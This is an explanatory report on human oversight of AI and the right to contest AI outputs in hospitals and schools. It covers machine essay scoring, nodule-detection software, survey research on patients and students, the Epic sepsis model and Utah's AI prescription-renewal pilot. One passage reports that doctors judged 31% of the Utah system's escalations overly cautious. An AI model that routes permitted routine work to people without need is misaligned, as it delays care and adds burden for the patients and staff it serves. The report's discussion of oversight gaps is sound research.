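# Human oversight and the right to contest AI outputs in health care and education

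## What are human oversight and contestation, and who does them?

Hospitals and schools now use artificial intelligence (AI) in judgements that staff used to make alone, such as whether a scan shows a growth or what score an essay deserves. Human oversight and contestation are two safeguards on this use. In human oversight, people monitor an AI system and can disregard its output, override it or stop the system. In contestation, the person whom the output concerns, such as a patient or student, challenges the result to have it reviewed and changed. Different people carry out the two safeguards, and an institution can have one without the other.

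### A lung scan and an essay

A woman has a chest CT scan through a lung cancer screening programme in England. Software marks and measures a nodule, a small growth in the lung that is usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technologies, accepts such software in screening only alongside a clinician's own review, and only while centres gather more evidence on it. For patients who already have symptoms, NICE limits the software to research.

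In the screening programme, a specialist radiologist reads the scan, sees the software's marks, and can overrule the software by dismissing a mark or reporting a nodule it missed. The patient may then go into surveillance, a series of repeat scans to check whether the nodule is growing. A patient expert told NICE's committee that the resulting anxiety can last a long time. A patient who doubts the reading can ask the doctor or hospital responsible for her care to look again, but the committee's discussion does not set out a procedure for such a request.

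The second case is a pupil in Massachusetts who writes an essay for the MCAS, the state's standardised tests. Massachusetts DESE (2024), the state's education department, describes the scoring process. The department's contractor uses thousands of essays scored by trained people to set up an automated scoring system, then tests it on more human-scored essays. The system then scores new essays and sends any it cannot score to a person. Human scorers also check a percentage of the responses; a department spokesperson put the share for essays at 10%. Many essays therefore receive a score without a human reading them. The contractor's scorers and the department, which monitors all scoring, can overrule the machine, but the pupil's own teacher cannot.

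The pupil cannot appeal directly either. Massachusetts DESE's *Standards for Competency Determination and Local Graduation Requirements* allows only the school district's superintendent, or someone the superintendent designates, to file a score appeal. The appeal requires a parent's written consent and is available only for the grade 10 tests. The state's education commissioner then decides whether two human scorers should rescore the work, and the new score may be lower.

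According to *Using AI in marking* (2026) by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, marking decisions for GCSEs and A levels, the main school examinations there, require human judgement. An AI system therefore cannot be the sole marker, and students can challenge a mark and get it reviewed.

### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. It is useful when a nurse happens to notice a strange result, but because oversight is deliberate, a hospital has it only if it has assigned the job to someone, trained that person and given the role a place in the organisation.

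An overseer can intervene by correcting a result, halting a process, passing a case to a senior colleague or having the system retrained. An override is an intervention in which the overseer replaces or reverses an AI output. For example, a radiologist who dismisses a false nodule mark overrides the software. A clinical lead who suspends the software for a whole group of patients intervenes without overriding any individual result.

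Overseers need not be a separate class of staff. Gaube and colleagues give the example of radiology software that checks head scans for bleeding. Several people oversee it, and each can see or act on something the others cannot. The radiologist who writes the report both uses the software and oversees it, case by case. Senior radiologists and safety staff review the accumulated record, perhaps weekly or monthly, for problems that no single scan would reveal, such as a slow loss of accuracy after a change of scanner. Regulators and compliance officers check whether the hospital complies with the law and its contracts.

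Effective oversight takes more than a job title. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, draws on earlier research to set out four conditions. The system must offer a way to override it, and the operator must have the information to judge its output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The paper adds that organisations must allow enough time for review. Poland's public employment service fell short of these conditions when it used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the formal authority to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A radiologist who may dismiss an AI system's mark on an image but has no time to look at the image again is in a similar position.

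### Forms of oversight and their cost in staff time

Institutions have to decide how many outputs a person reviews, and whether the review happens before or after an output takes effect. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes human approval of outputs from monitoring with the option to intervene. She notes that monitoring can cover every output or only samples.

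The most demanding arrangement requires a person to check and approve every output before it takes effect. It is also called prior review or "human in the loop". The University of Exeter's *Guidance on AI in Marking and Feedback* requires a subject expert to read all assessed student work and approve any AI output about it. London School of Economics guidance likewise bars AI tools from making marking decisions independently. Under this arrangement, people still do all the reading they did before, and they must read the AI output too. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, points out that the main attraction of AI marking is that it produces many marks quickly, and that verifying each one takes away much of that gain.

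Any time saved is harder to estimate for scans. Software might shorten the search for nodules even though the radiologist still reads the whole scan. NICE's committee considered this unproven for ordinary hospital work, where radiologists are often interrupted and another tool could slow them down. Radiologists have protected time for screening, but the committee wanted confirmation that the software saves time there too.

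Under supervision with power to intervene, or "human on the loop", outputs take effect unless a person steps in. Texas uses a version one could call review by exception. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, an engine scores responses in the state's reading and language arts tests, and those with low confidence values go to human scorers. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that computers score roughly three-quarters of written responses. State officials estimated that using only human scorers for the new tests would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

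That saving is large, but the scorers see only the essays that the engine routes to them, so an essay with a wrong score and a high confidence value goes through without human review. Williamson warns that confidence measures in current AI models do not necessarily match their accuracy.

A periodic audit takes even less staff time. Staff examine a sample of outputs, or statistics about all of them, on a schedule and usually after the results have gone out (retrospective review). The Massachusetts check also samples a percentage of essays, but it runs during scoring. In the version with the least human involvement that Williamson describes, experts monitor only the statistical properties of the scores and need not read any essays. Williamson considers it an open question for the regulator whether this still counts as meaningful human involvement.

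For every hundred essays, the Exeter rule requires a hundred human readings, the Texas arrangement about twenty-five, and a 10% sample ten, plus any the machine could not score. An audit can reveal patterns that someone reading single essays would miss, such as lower scores for one group of pupils across a state. But a wrong score outside the sample stands unless somebody objects.

### Contestation, and why oversight does not supply it

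The person who received the score has the most reason to object to it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing information that this person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Revoking here includes reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. Contestation is the challenge itself. Unlike oversight, it requires the affected person, usually a layperson, to find the error or at least a good reason to suspect one.

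Huang and Grote consider only fully automated decisions, for simplicity. The machine-scored essay is close to fully automated, but the lung scan also involves a radiologist. The patient would challenge the radiologist's report, and to do that well might need to know how the radiologist interpreted the software's mark. The mark may have been right and the radiologist's use of it wrong, or the reverse.

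If the software marks a blood vessel as a nodule and the radiologist dismisses the mark, oversight has worked. The patient gets a clear result, never hears of the mark and has nothing to contest. If a grade 10 essay gets a machine score and falls outside the sample that people check, nobody has overseen that score, but an appeal may still send the essay to two human scorers. Evidence that people check a system's outputs therefore doesn't prove that those affected can challenge them, or vice versa.

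Oversight and contestation also tend to catch different errors. If the software and the radiologist both miss a nodule, the patient is told that none was found and has no reason to question the result. Better oversight might catch such an error, but contestation almost certainly will not, at least until symptoms appear. A pupil whose essay is scored too low does have a reason to question the result, and also knows what they were trying to argue, which is information no sampling scheme can provide.

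Oversight and contestation overlap when a person reviews an output that someone has contested, which Lauber-Rönsberg counts as a form of human involvement. The same scorer might handle both routine checks and appeals, which differ in who initiates them.

### Explanation, recourse and refusal

People who receive an AI-based result may want an explanation of why the output came out as it did, rather than a review. An explanation can prompt a challenge or make one unnecessary. For example, a pupil who learns that their essay never addressed the question may accept the score. People can also challenge a result without an explanation. Huang and Grote observe that a figure for the model's uncertainty about a case is not really an explanation but could help someone argue for overturning the result. Still, a lack of reasons makes a challenge harder, and Ofqual raises this concern about AI-generated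 marks, for which explanations may be unreliable or unavailable.

In recourse, the affected person leaves the original result in place and changes their own inputs to get a better one next time. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Similarly, a pupil told that their essay lacked evidence can include more in the next test, but the first score stays the same. A person seeking recourse treats the original decision as sound, whereas a person challenging it suspects that it was not.

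People seeking recourse need to know which things they could have changed to get a different result, whereas people complaining of discrimination often need to know whether the result depended on things they cannot readily change, such as race or age. A school that only tells pupils how to score higher next time has therefore not given them the means to contest their current score. The patient has almost no recourse, because she cannot change the nodule to get a different reading.

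Refusal means declining the use of AI in one's own case, ideally before there is any output. For example, a patient asks for a reading without the software, or a parent asks for a human scorer. If the hospital or school agrees, there is no AI output to contest. A right to appeal a score does not include the right to prevent AI from scoring the essay. Whether an institution should use the system at all is a separate question, which Huang and Grote discuss as "justification". It concerns the whole population of patients or pupils.

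People who do not know that AI is in use cannot refuse it, and they can hardly challenge its part in a decision. A patient whose hospital does not tell her it used AI can question her diagnosis, but she cannot ask what the AI contributed to it. In its guidance, LSE asks staff to tell students when and how they use AI tools in marking.

### What "high-risk" means

Regulators call an AI system "high-risk" because of what people use it for, not how often it errs. Accurate software can still be high-risk if its rare mistakes damage someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, which Langer and colleagues report are the interests that human oversight under the EU's AI Act aims to protect. In health care, a missed tumour delays treatment, and a false alarm brings needless scans and worry. In education, grades and admissions help decide who goes on to which university or job, and a system that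 marks down one group of pupils threatens their rights to education and equal treatment. The Act therefore places strict duties, including human oversight, on many AI-based medical devices and on systems that grade or admit students. Examiners also call some tests "high stakes", but that term describes how much a result matters to the student and has no legal force under the Act. EU law does not cover a screening scan in England or a state test in Massachusetts, but a hospital or school inside the EU that used AI for the same purposes could well have to meet these duties.

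## What do patients, clinicians, students and teachers want, and why?

Most of the patients, clinicians and students in recent studies accept AI if a person makes the final decision. Their reasons for wanting this differ, and those reasons affect which safeguard would help. A competent overseer can address a fear of errors, but a patient who feels that the system misunderstood her may also need a way to object.

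### Patients and the public

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The patients generally supported the use of AI in hospitals, but they preferred systems that explain their outputs and wanted doctors to lead decisions. The sample was not random, so the results may not hold for all patients in those countries. Still, these preferences are unlikely to be specific to one health system, because they appeared across so many hospitals.

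The survey *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 US adults which arrangement they would trust most in a complex case. Almost 63% chose a doctor working alone, and 27% chose a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then consults AI for a second opinion. Only 8% chose AI making the first diagnosis with a doctor checking it, which is a standard form of human oversight. Most respondents wanted the doctor to make the first diagnosis rather than only check the AI's.

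People may answer differently when they know how good the AI is. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, showed 3,000 US adults six pairs each of imaginary clinic visits for a rash and asked them to choose one visit from each pair. In every visit, an AI model made an initial diagnosis from a photograph. The visits differed at random in six features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed how likely people were to choose a visit, averaged over the other features.

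| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in probability of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
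| AI trained on data that represent the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the FDA, the US medical device regulator | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Respondents valued a clinician's presence, but they gave more weight to the AI matching a specialist. They treated the clinician as one attractive feature among several, not as a requirement. The averages do not show whether a clinician mattered less when the AI was excellent. Respondents were told only that a clinician was present, not that the clinician checked the diagnosis, so some may have valued the clinician as someone to talk to.

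*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils, which advise hospitals on care, and interviewed 20 of them. In the interviews, members wanted the clinician to interpret the AI's output, explain it to them and make the final decision. In the survey, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average agreement was 1.38 for giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions and 4.48 for telling all patients how AI is used in their care. Nearly all the members were White, four in five had a university degree, and all already worked with their hospitals, so they may trust hospitals more than other patients do.

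Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, sought out people whom medical AI might serve badly, and 17 of their 20 UK participants belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. The researchers described a prototype that collects emergency patients' symptoms and vital signs, then suggests possible conditions and tests for a practitioner to approve. Eleven participants trusted medical AI only sometimes or with reservations, and four did not trust it. All 20 named at least three possible harms.

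Alves, Alhussein and colleagues (2025) held online workshops about AI for Parkinson's disease with 11 patients and six health professionals, reported in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*. The patients strongly preferred to have professionals oversee AI systems. The project recruited people who already had a basic understanding of AI, but it was still developing its tools, so participants gave opinions about future care rather than reports of experience.

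In *Perceptions and insights*, Knyahnytskyi, Eadie and colleagues (2025) surveyed patients at a psychiatric clinic in Kingston, Ontario, that used software to analyse patients' written accounts and questionnaires. The software estimated how severe their symptoms were and suggested how urgently they needed a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist reviewed every recommendation. Of the 101 patients in the project, 45 answered the survey. Many welcomed quicker access to care, and several stressed the need for human oversight. One patient, who worked in AI, wanted a human in the loop and people to "monitor the behaviour of the systems consistently". Since the survey was optional, patients with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

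### Clinicians

Clinicians also want the final say, but they approach the question as users of the tool. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency staff at a hospital group in Atlanta and interviewed 11. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important.

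Darla and colleagues interpret the gap between 79% and 47% as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency, but the two questions measure different things. A doctor can believe that explanations help and also that current systems often err. The interviews support this interpretation more directly. An emergency physician wanted to check that a recommendation made logical sense before trusting it, and a nurse practitioner said that staff should be able to override a supportive tool.

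Only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice, and the interviews used mock alerts. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 33 health workers in Kenya who had used a real system for newborn care. The tablet-based system recommends tests and treatment, with a link to the relevant page of the national guidelines. A health worker must acknowledge, modify or reject each recommendation before continuing.

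Of the 33 workers, 26 (79%) rated human oversight as very or extremely important. Seventeen named over-dependence on technology as their main concern, and ten named inaccurate recommendations. Thirty still found the system useful. None had used AI or similar decision support before, and the training they all received on this system presented human review as part of the job. Their answers may partly repeat that training. The evaluation compared the recommendations with expert opinion but did not examine whether workers accepted or changed them, so it cannot show whether workers who valued oversight practised it.

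### Students and teachers

Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026), in *Humanizing AI Grading*, asked 27 undergraduates to compare two sets of feedback on the same programming project. Teaching assistants had already graded the projects, and the researchers then had ChatGPT assess them using the same marking criteria. About 60% of the students found the teaching assistants' feedback fairer and 55% trusted it more, but 57% found the AI's feedback clearer. The 55% is about 15 students, so there would have been no majority on trust if two of them had changed their minds.

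When the students rated the AI's feedback on its own, they gave it 4.2 out of 5 for fairness and 4.03 for trust. Comparing the AI with a person made its weaknesses matter more to them.

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about an AI grader would make students more willing to accept its grading. The study recruited 155 students from an introductory computing course to explain pieces of code in plain English, and AI graded their explanations. A random group of 81 learned how the grader worked and how accurate it had been on earlier students' answers. The other 74 learned only that AI was grading them.

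Learning that an AI grader was accurate improved students' opinion of it but did not make them more willing to let it grade their exams. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated its accuracy at 0.90, against 0.59 in the other group, while their willingness averaged 0.78, against 0.84. Both groups were almost exactly neutral about waiting a week for feedback from a person instead of getting it from AI at once.

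Some students in this experiment thought the AI was suitable for practice but wanted a person to verify real grades. When the researchers asked for any other comments, two of the 44 students who replied in the less informed group asked for verification, and none of the 53 in the informed group did. The course's staff already checked automated exam grades and took appeals from students. Orgill and colleagues suggest that students may have felt comfortable with AI grading because they could get mistakes corrected.

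Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, found a mild preference for AI-assisted grading in a machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. On a five-point scale, students' average preference for it over manual grading ranged from 3.7 to 4.0 across four assessments. Only seven of the course's 24 students answered this survey, so the result is weak evidence about students elsewhere. It may also be compatible with the 27-student study by Riahi and colleagues, who asked students to compare feedback from AI with feedback from a person. In Qatar, instructors reviewed every score before releasing it. A student could prefer a teaching assistant to AI alone, and prefer AI with an instructor's review to either.

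These studies offer only indirect evidence about teachers. Riahi and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers wanted automated grading because they had too many submissions to assess. The staff in Qatar also wanted to save time, and estimated that grading one assignment by hand took about ten hours. But they kept the ability to edit the AI's marking criteria before it graded anything, and to change any score before students saw it. They had not yet measured how long their reviews took, so Williamson's warning that checking every mark can use up much of the time saved could still apply.

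### The reasons people give

People often want oversight because they fear errors. In the Parkinson's workshops, a patient worried that a false positive could be disastrous for someone who then believed their life was over. Health workers in Kenya also had reason to worry, because specialists who reviewed 118 of the system's recommendations rated 12 as incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. The specialists found only five incorrect citations, so at least seven of the incorrect recommendations came with a citation they accepted. A worker who checked only the citation could have approved those recommendations.

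Some people worry as much about the human overseer's errors as about the AI's. More of the Kenyan health workers worried about over-dependence on AI than about its inaccuracy. In Atlanta, 79% of the clinicians agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk, and an intensive care physician worried that staff were already losing skills in examining patients. Members of the public were also worried. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine*, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too heavily on AI, and 94% thought it at least very important that doctors receive training in its limitations. These answers complicate the demand for human oversight, because people want clinicians to correct the AI but doubt that they will stay independent enough to do so.

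A second group of complaints concerns missing context. A patient in Kingston thought the software could miss a "gut feeling" and anyone who did not fit the usual pattern. Another said the AI had diagnosed depression when the real problem was attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). This patient had misunderstood the software's role, since it did not make diagnoses and a psychiatrist had reviewed its recommendations, but the complaint may still have contained important medical information. Students likewise said that teaching assistants understood their effort and knew about requirements that the rubric left out. One objected that the AI had missed features in a project and given it 29 out of 68.

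An overseer who sees only the form or essay given to the AI may not notice what is missing. The patient or student often knows, which is one reason to give them a way to object as well. Several people in the UK interviews feared that a system would dismiss their account because they spoke with an accent or because doctors had disregarded them in the past. One thought it would be harder to argue with a robot than with a person. Adding a member of staff will not solve this problem if staff share the assumptions built into the system about who is credible.

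Some people, however, hesitate to give a human the last word because they expect AI to be fairer. A Parkinson's patient expected AI to make diagnosis fairer because an algorithm would have no prejudice, and a student in Qatar saw less grader bias as AI's main benefit. Two UK participants thought they might disclose more to a machine because it would not judge them. AI may not be fairer, though, since it can reproduce bias in its training data.

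Accountability is a separate concern from accuracy. A clinician in the Parkinson's workshops compared AI to a CT scanner, where the doctor is responsible for interpreting the result and nobody blames the machine. On this view, clinicians need the power to override AI because they will be blamed if it is wrong. Another clinician thought the responsibility would shift if an employer imposed the AI on staff. Participants in the UK interviews spread responsibility more widely, across developers, regulators and the organisations that use the system. Patients mainly wanted to know who would be responsible for a mistake, while clinicians also wanted to avoid being held responsible for a tool they could not control.

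Clinicians want control over how AI enters their work, and some patients want to decide whether it is used in their care at all. In Atlanta, ten of the 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that let them choose whether to review the AI's advice, although the alternatives also differed in other ways. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey in Wales, most members of the public said that patients should be able to refuse AI in their care, and most health professionals said that clinicians should be able to refuse it in their practice. These wishes can conflict when a clinician relies on a tool that a patient does not want.

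The advisory council members in the US were less insistent that patients should be able to opt out, giving the idea an average score of 3.33 out of 5. Their close ties to hospitals may explain the difference. In Wales, support for a right of refusal was stronger among people with a negative or uncertain attitude to AI, so an average can understate how much some groups care.

Many patients also want empathy, which even a perfectly accurate system might not provide. Participants in the UK interviews associated medical AI with isolation and doubted that a machine could understand grief or abuse. One did not want to learn about a serious diagnosis such as cancer from an AI-generated report. Psychiatric patients in Kingston also missed personal connection, even though a psychiatrist reviewed the software's recommendations. A reviewer whom the patient never meets can correct an error but cannot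 offer comfort or explain bad news, so patients who ask for a human in the loop may want to see that person face to face.

Others distrust the institution behind the AI. A participant in the UK interviews feared abuse by governments and the technology industry, and another thought regulators struggled to keep pace with AI. A clinician in the Parkinson's workshops worried that companies might use patients' data to deny them insurance. The US advisory council members said hospitals would have to earn their trust through clear rules, trained staff and evidence that the systems work. A hospital employee who oversees the hospital's own AI may do little to reassure people with these concerns. In the rash experiment, certification by the local hospital made people more willing to choose a visit, but approval from a national regulator had a larger effect.

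### When people accept less oversight

People often accept less human involvement when they think less is at stake. Participants in the UK interviews were more comfortable with AI scheduling appointments than with AI dealing with patients. One thought a human should always be involved in critical areas such as health care, but systems could run independently elsewhere if people could step in after an error. Another worried about a system making decisions without a human, then added, "but that is the point of having the system, not so?"

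Advisory council members made a similar distinction about information. One thought a single notice in each care setting would be enough for routine uses, but members expected more explanation and choice when AI affected their treatment. Students also distinguished between uses. In the experiment on transparency, both groups were slightly keener on AI feedback while preparing for exams (1.07 and 0.95) than on AI grading of the exams (0.78 and 0.84).

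People sometimes misjudge the stakes. A patient in Kingston would accept AI for intake but not for diagnosis or continuing treatment. But a mistake at intake could make a severely ill person wait longer for a psychiatrist. Need may also have affected patients' answers. The clinic had invited people from its waiting list, and one said the project gave them access to a psychiatrist they could not reach through their family doctor. Someone in that position may accept a system because the alternative is no care, even if they think oversight is important.

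Among the Atlanta clinicians, trust in AI was lower for sicker patients. Three-quarters trusted it for stable patients on a ward, 47% for patients who were getting worse and 44% for critically ill patients. Darla and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians think harder cases need more human judgement. But the pattern partly reversed when they took five clinicians through a hypothetical case of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The five were sceptical of AI for routine first steps and more open to it for complex choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Perhaps they saw little need for AI where a standard procedure already told them what to do. Five people are too few to be sure, but their answers suggest that clinicians consider how useful the advice is as well as how dangerous a mistake would be.

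### Appeals and monitoring over time

Participants in these studies talked about human oversight more often than about challenging a result, but researchers also asked less about challenges, so the difference does not show that participants cared less about them. In the rash experiment, for example, people could choose a visit with a clinician or an approved AI system, but no visit offered a second opinion or an appeal. The Kenyan survey asked health workers how important oversight was but did not ask the newborns' parents what they wanted.

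Some people raised the subject of contesting decisions or errors when they had the chance. Participants in the UK interviews saw the lack of a clear way to challenge decisions as a problem. One suggested a page where patients could check and confirm their answers, which might prevent some disputes by catching mistakes before the system used the answers. Members of the US advisory councils wanted to be able to object to errors in their medical records, and feared that inaccurate data could harm them permanently.

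Stein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a clinician who disagrees with an AI output need not tell the patient. They argue that patients have entrusted the final judgement to the clinician, who already weighs conflicting test results without explaining each one. This argument makes sense if patients want only oversight, but it is less convincing if they also want to contest decisions, because a patient who never learns that the software raised a concern cannot ask why the doctor dismissed it. The council members wanted standard procedures for disagreements between AI and clinicians.

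Students in Qatar rated their comfort with asking for a regrade at 4.0 out of 5, but none asked for one in the four AI-assisted assessments. They may have thought the scores were right, especially as instructors had already reviewed them. The survey, which covered only seven people, may also have missed reasons they had for not complaining. A stated willingness to appeal is therefore a poor guide to how many people will do so.

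Many patients may not know that there is an AI output to challenge. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a survey at a US public hospital system, 84% of respondents were familiar with commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosing disease. Only 5% of those invited took part, so awareness among all the system's patients could be higher or lower. Low awareness also makes opinion surveys less reliable, since people may be forming a view of medical AI for the first time as they answer.

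Few participants discussed how oversight should change over time. The Kingston patient who worked in AI wanted consistent monitoring, which suggests that oversight should continue after launch. A Parkinson's patient expected to trust AI more as its results became more accurate, although people still tended to trust a human professional more. Neither asked for extra monitoring in the first weeks of use. Darla and colleagues propose testing a gradual introduction that starts with less seriously ill patients because clinicians trust AI most in those cases, but those are not necessarily the cases where it makes the fewest errors.

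## Why monitor most closely at the start, and when can it be reduced?

Hospitals and schools have the most reason to watch an AI system closely just after it goes live, because they know least about it then. The developer may have tested it thoroughly, but on patients or pupils elsewhere. Once staff have checked many outputs and found few errors, they learn less from each further check, though it takes as long as the first. Many plans therefore start with heavy review and reduce it later. Utah has published such a plan for an AI system that renews prescriptions, and the pilot has produced early results and a dispute with the state's doctors.

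### Why a system can pass its tests and fail on arrival

An AI system learns patterns from past cases, and some of those patterns hold only where the cases came from. A hospital may treat older or sicker patients than those in the developer's data. A school may have many pupils still learning English, whose essays differ from those used to set up the scoring engine. Different scanners produce slightly different images, and one hospital may record blood results hours later than another. Staff can also use a system in ways its developer did not expect. If it raises many false alarms, nurses may stop responding to the true ones, and no test on stored data would reveal that.

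A sepsis model from Epic, a US electronic health records company, is a well-known historical example. Sepsis, the reaction to infection that can end in septic shock, needs early treatment. Epic built the model, a fairly simple statistical formula by today's standards, from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals later used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

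The researchers measured how well the model ranked patients by risk using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found an AUC of 0.63 in Michigan.

At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Clinicians were already treating many of those cases, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

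Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which it said customers should do before using it. Epic thereby partly conceded that the published accuracy did not carry over to a new hospital without local work. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

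### Silent trials, prior review and later checks

A hospital can find this kind of failure before it affects anyone by running a silent trial. The system processes real cases as they arrive, but staff do not see its outputs, and researchers later compare them with what happened to the patients. *The Silent Trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, the same as guessing.

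The researchers traced the fall to differences in the infants' ages, the kidney affected and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data. No infant's treatment had depended on the faulty version. A school system could similarly have an engine score essays alongside human markers for one exam season and release only the human scores.

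Silent trials can detect faulty inputs, poor accuracy and an unmanageable number of alerts. But nobody acts on the outputs, so these trials cannot show whether a busy doctor would follow a bad recommendation. Prior review can begin to show that, because staff have to act on each output. It can also stop an error before it does harm, if the reviewer has the information to recognise it.

Reviewing every output after it is used finds many of the errors that review before use would find, but later. A doctor who discovers a wrong prescription renewal two days afterwards can still phone the patient, who may already have taken the drug. The delay can also help, because the reviewer may know things nobody knew at the time, such as a pharmacist's query or a new side effect. Reviewing only a sample, as in the Massachusetts essay checks, can reveal common errors and gradual trends but misses most individual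 errors.

### How the Utah pilot works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily exempt companies from state rules so they can test AI products. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, and the company's system went live in January 2026. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is signed despite the word "Draft" in its title.

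A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. The patient then answers questions about why they take the drug, whether it is working, and any side effects, allergies, other medicines or recent changes in health. If the system determines that a renewal is appropriate, it can authorise a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Pharmacists can send any renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor's review at any point or complain to the state.

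The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

Some news reports describe the phases differently from the signed agreement. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement counts patients, not prescriptions, and sets no separate quota for each class. It lists about 190 permitted drugs in at least nine classes, so a quota of 250 for each class would have required at least 2,250 prior reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside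 Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all cases in that phase.

Most of Doctronic's evidence before launch came from kinds of care other than renewing long-term prescriptions. Its proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The state acknowledges in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a patient's history matters most in managing chronic disease, where a doctor needs to know how kidney function or blood pressure has changed. Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the limited evidence before launch and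 the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation, which the state has since started.

### The early results

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases during the pilot's first five months and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

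Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI and the doctor both approved about 655. In another 65, the AI would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted to know more first, and without prior review those renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy. The AI escalated the other 280, and doctors thought about 87 of those escalations were unnecessary.

Those 65 cases were not necessarily dangerous. A second doctor who reviewed the disputed renewals usually disagreed with the request for more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Utah officials wrote in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page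 reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. However, outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses.

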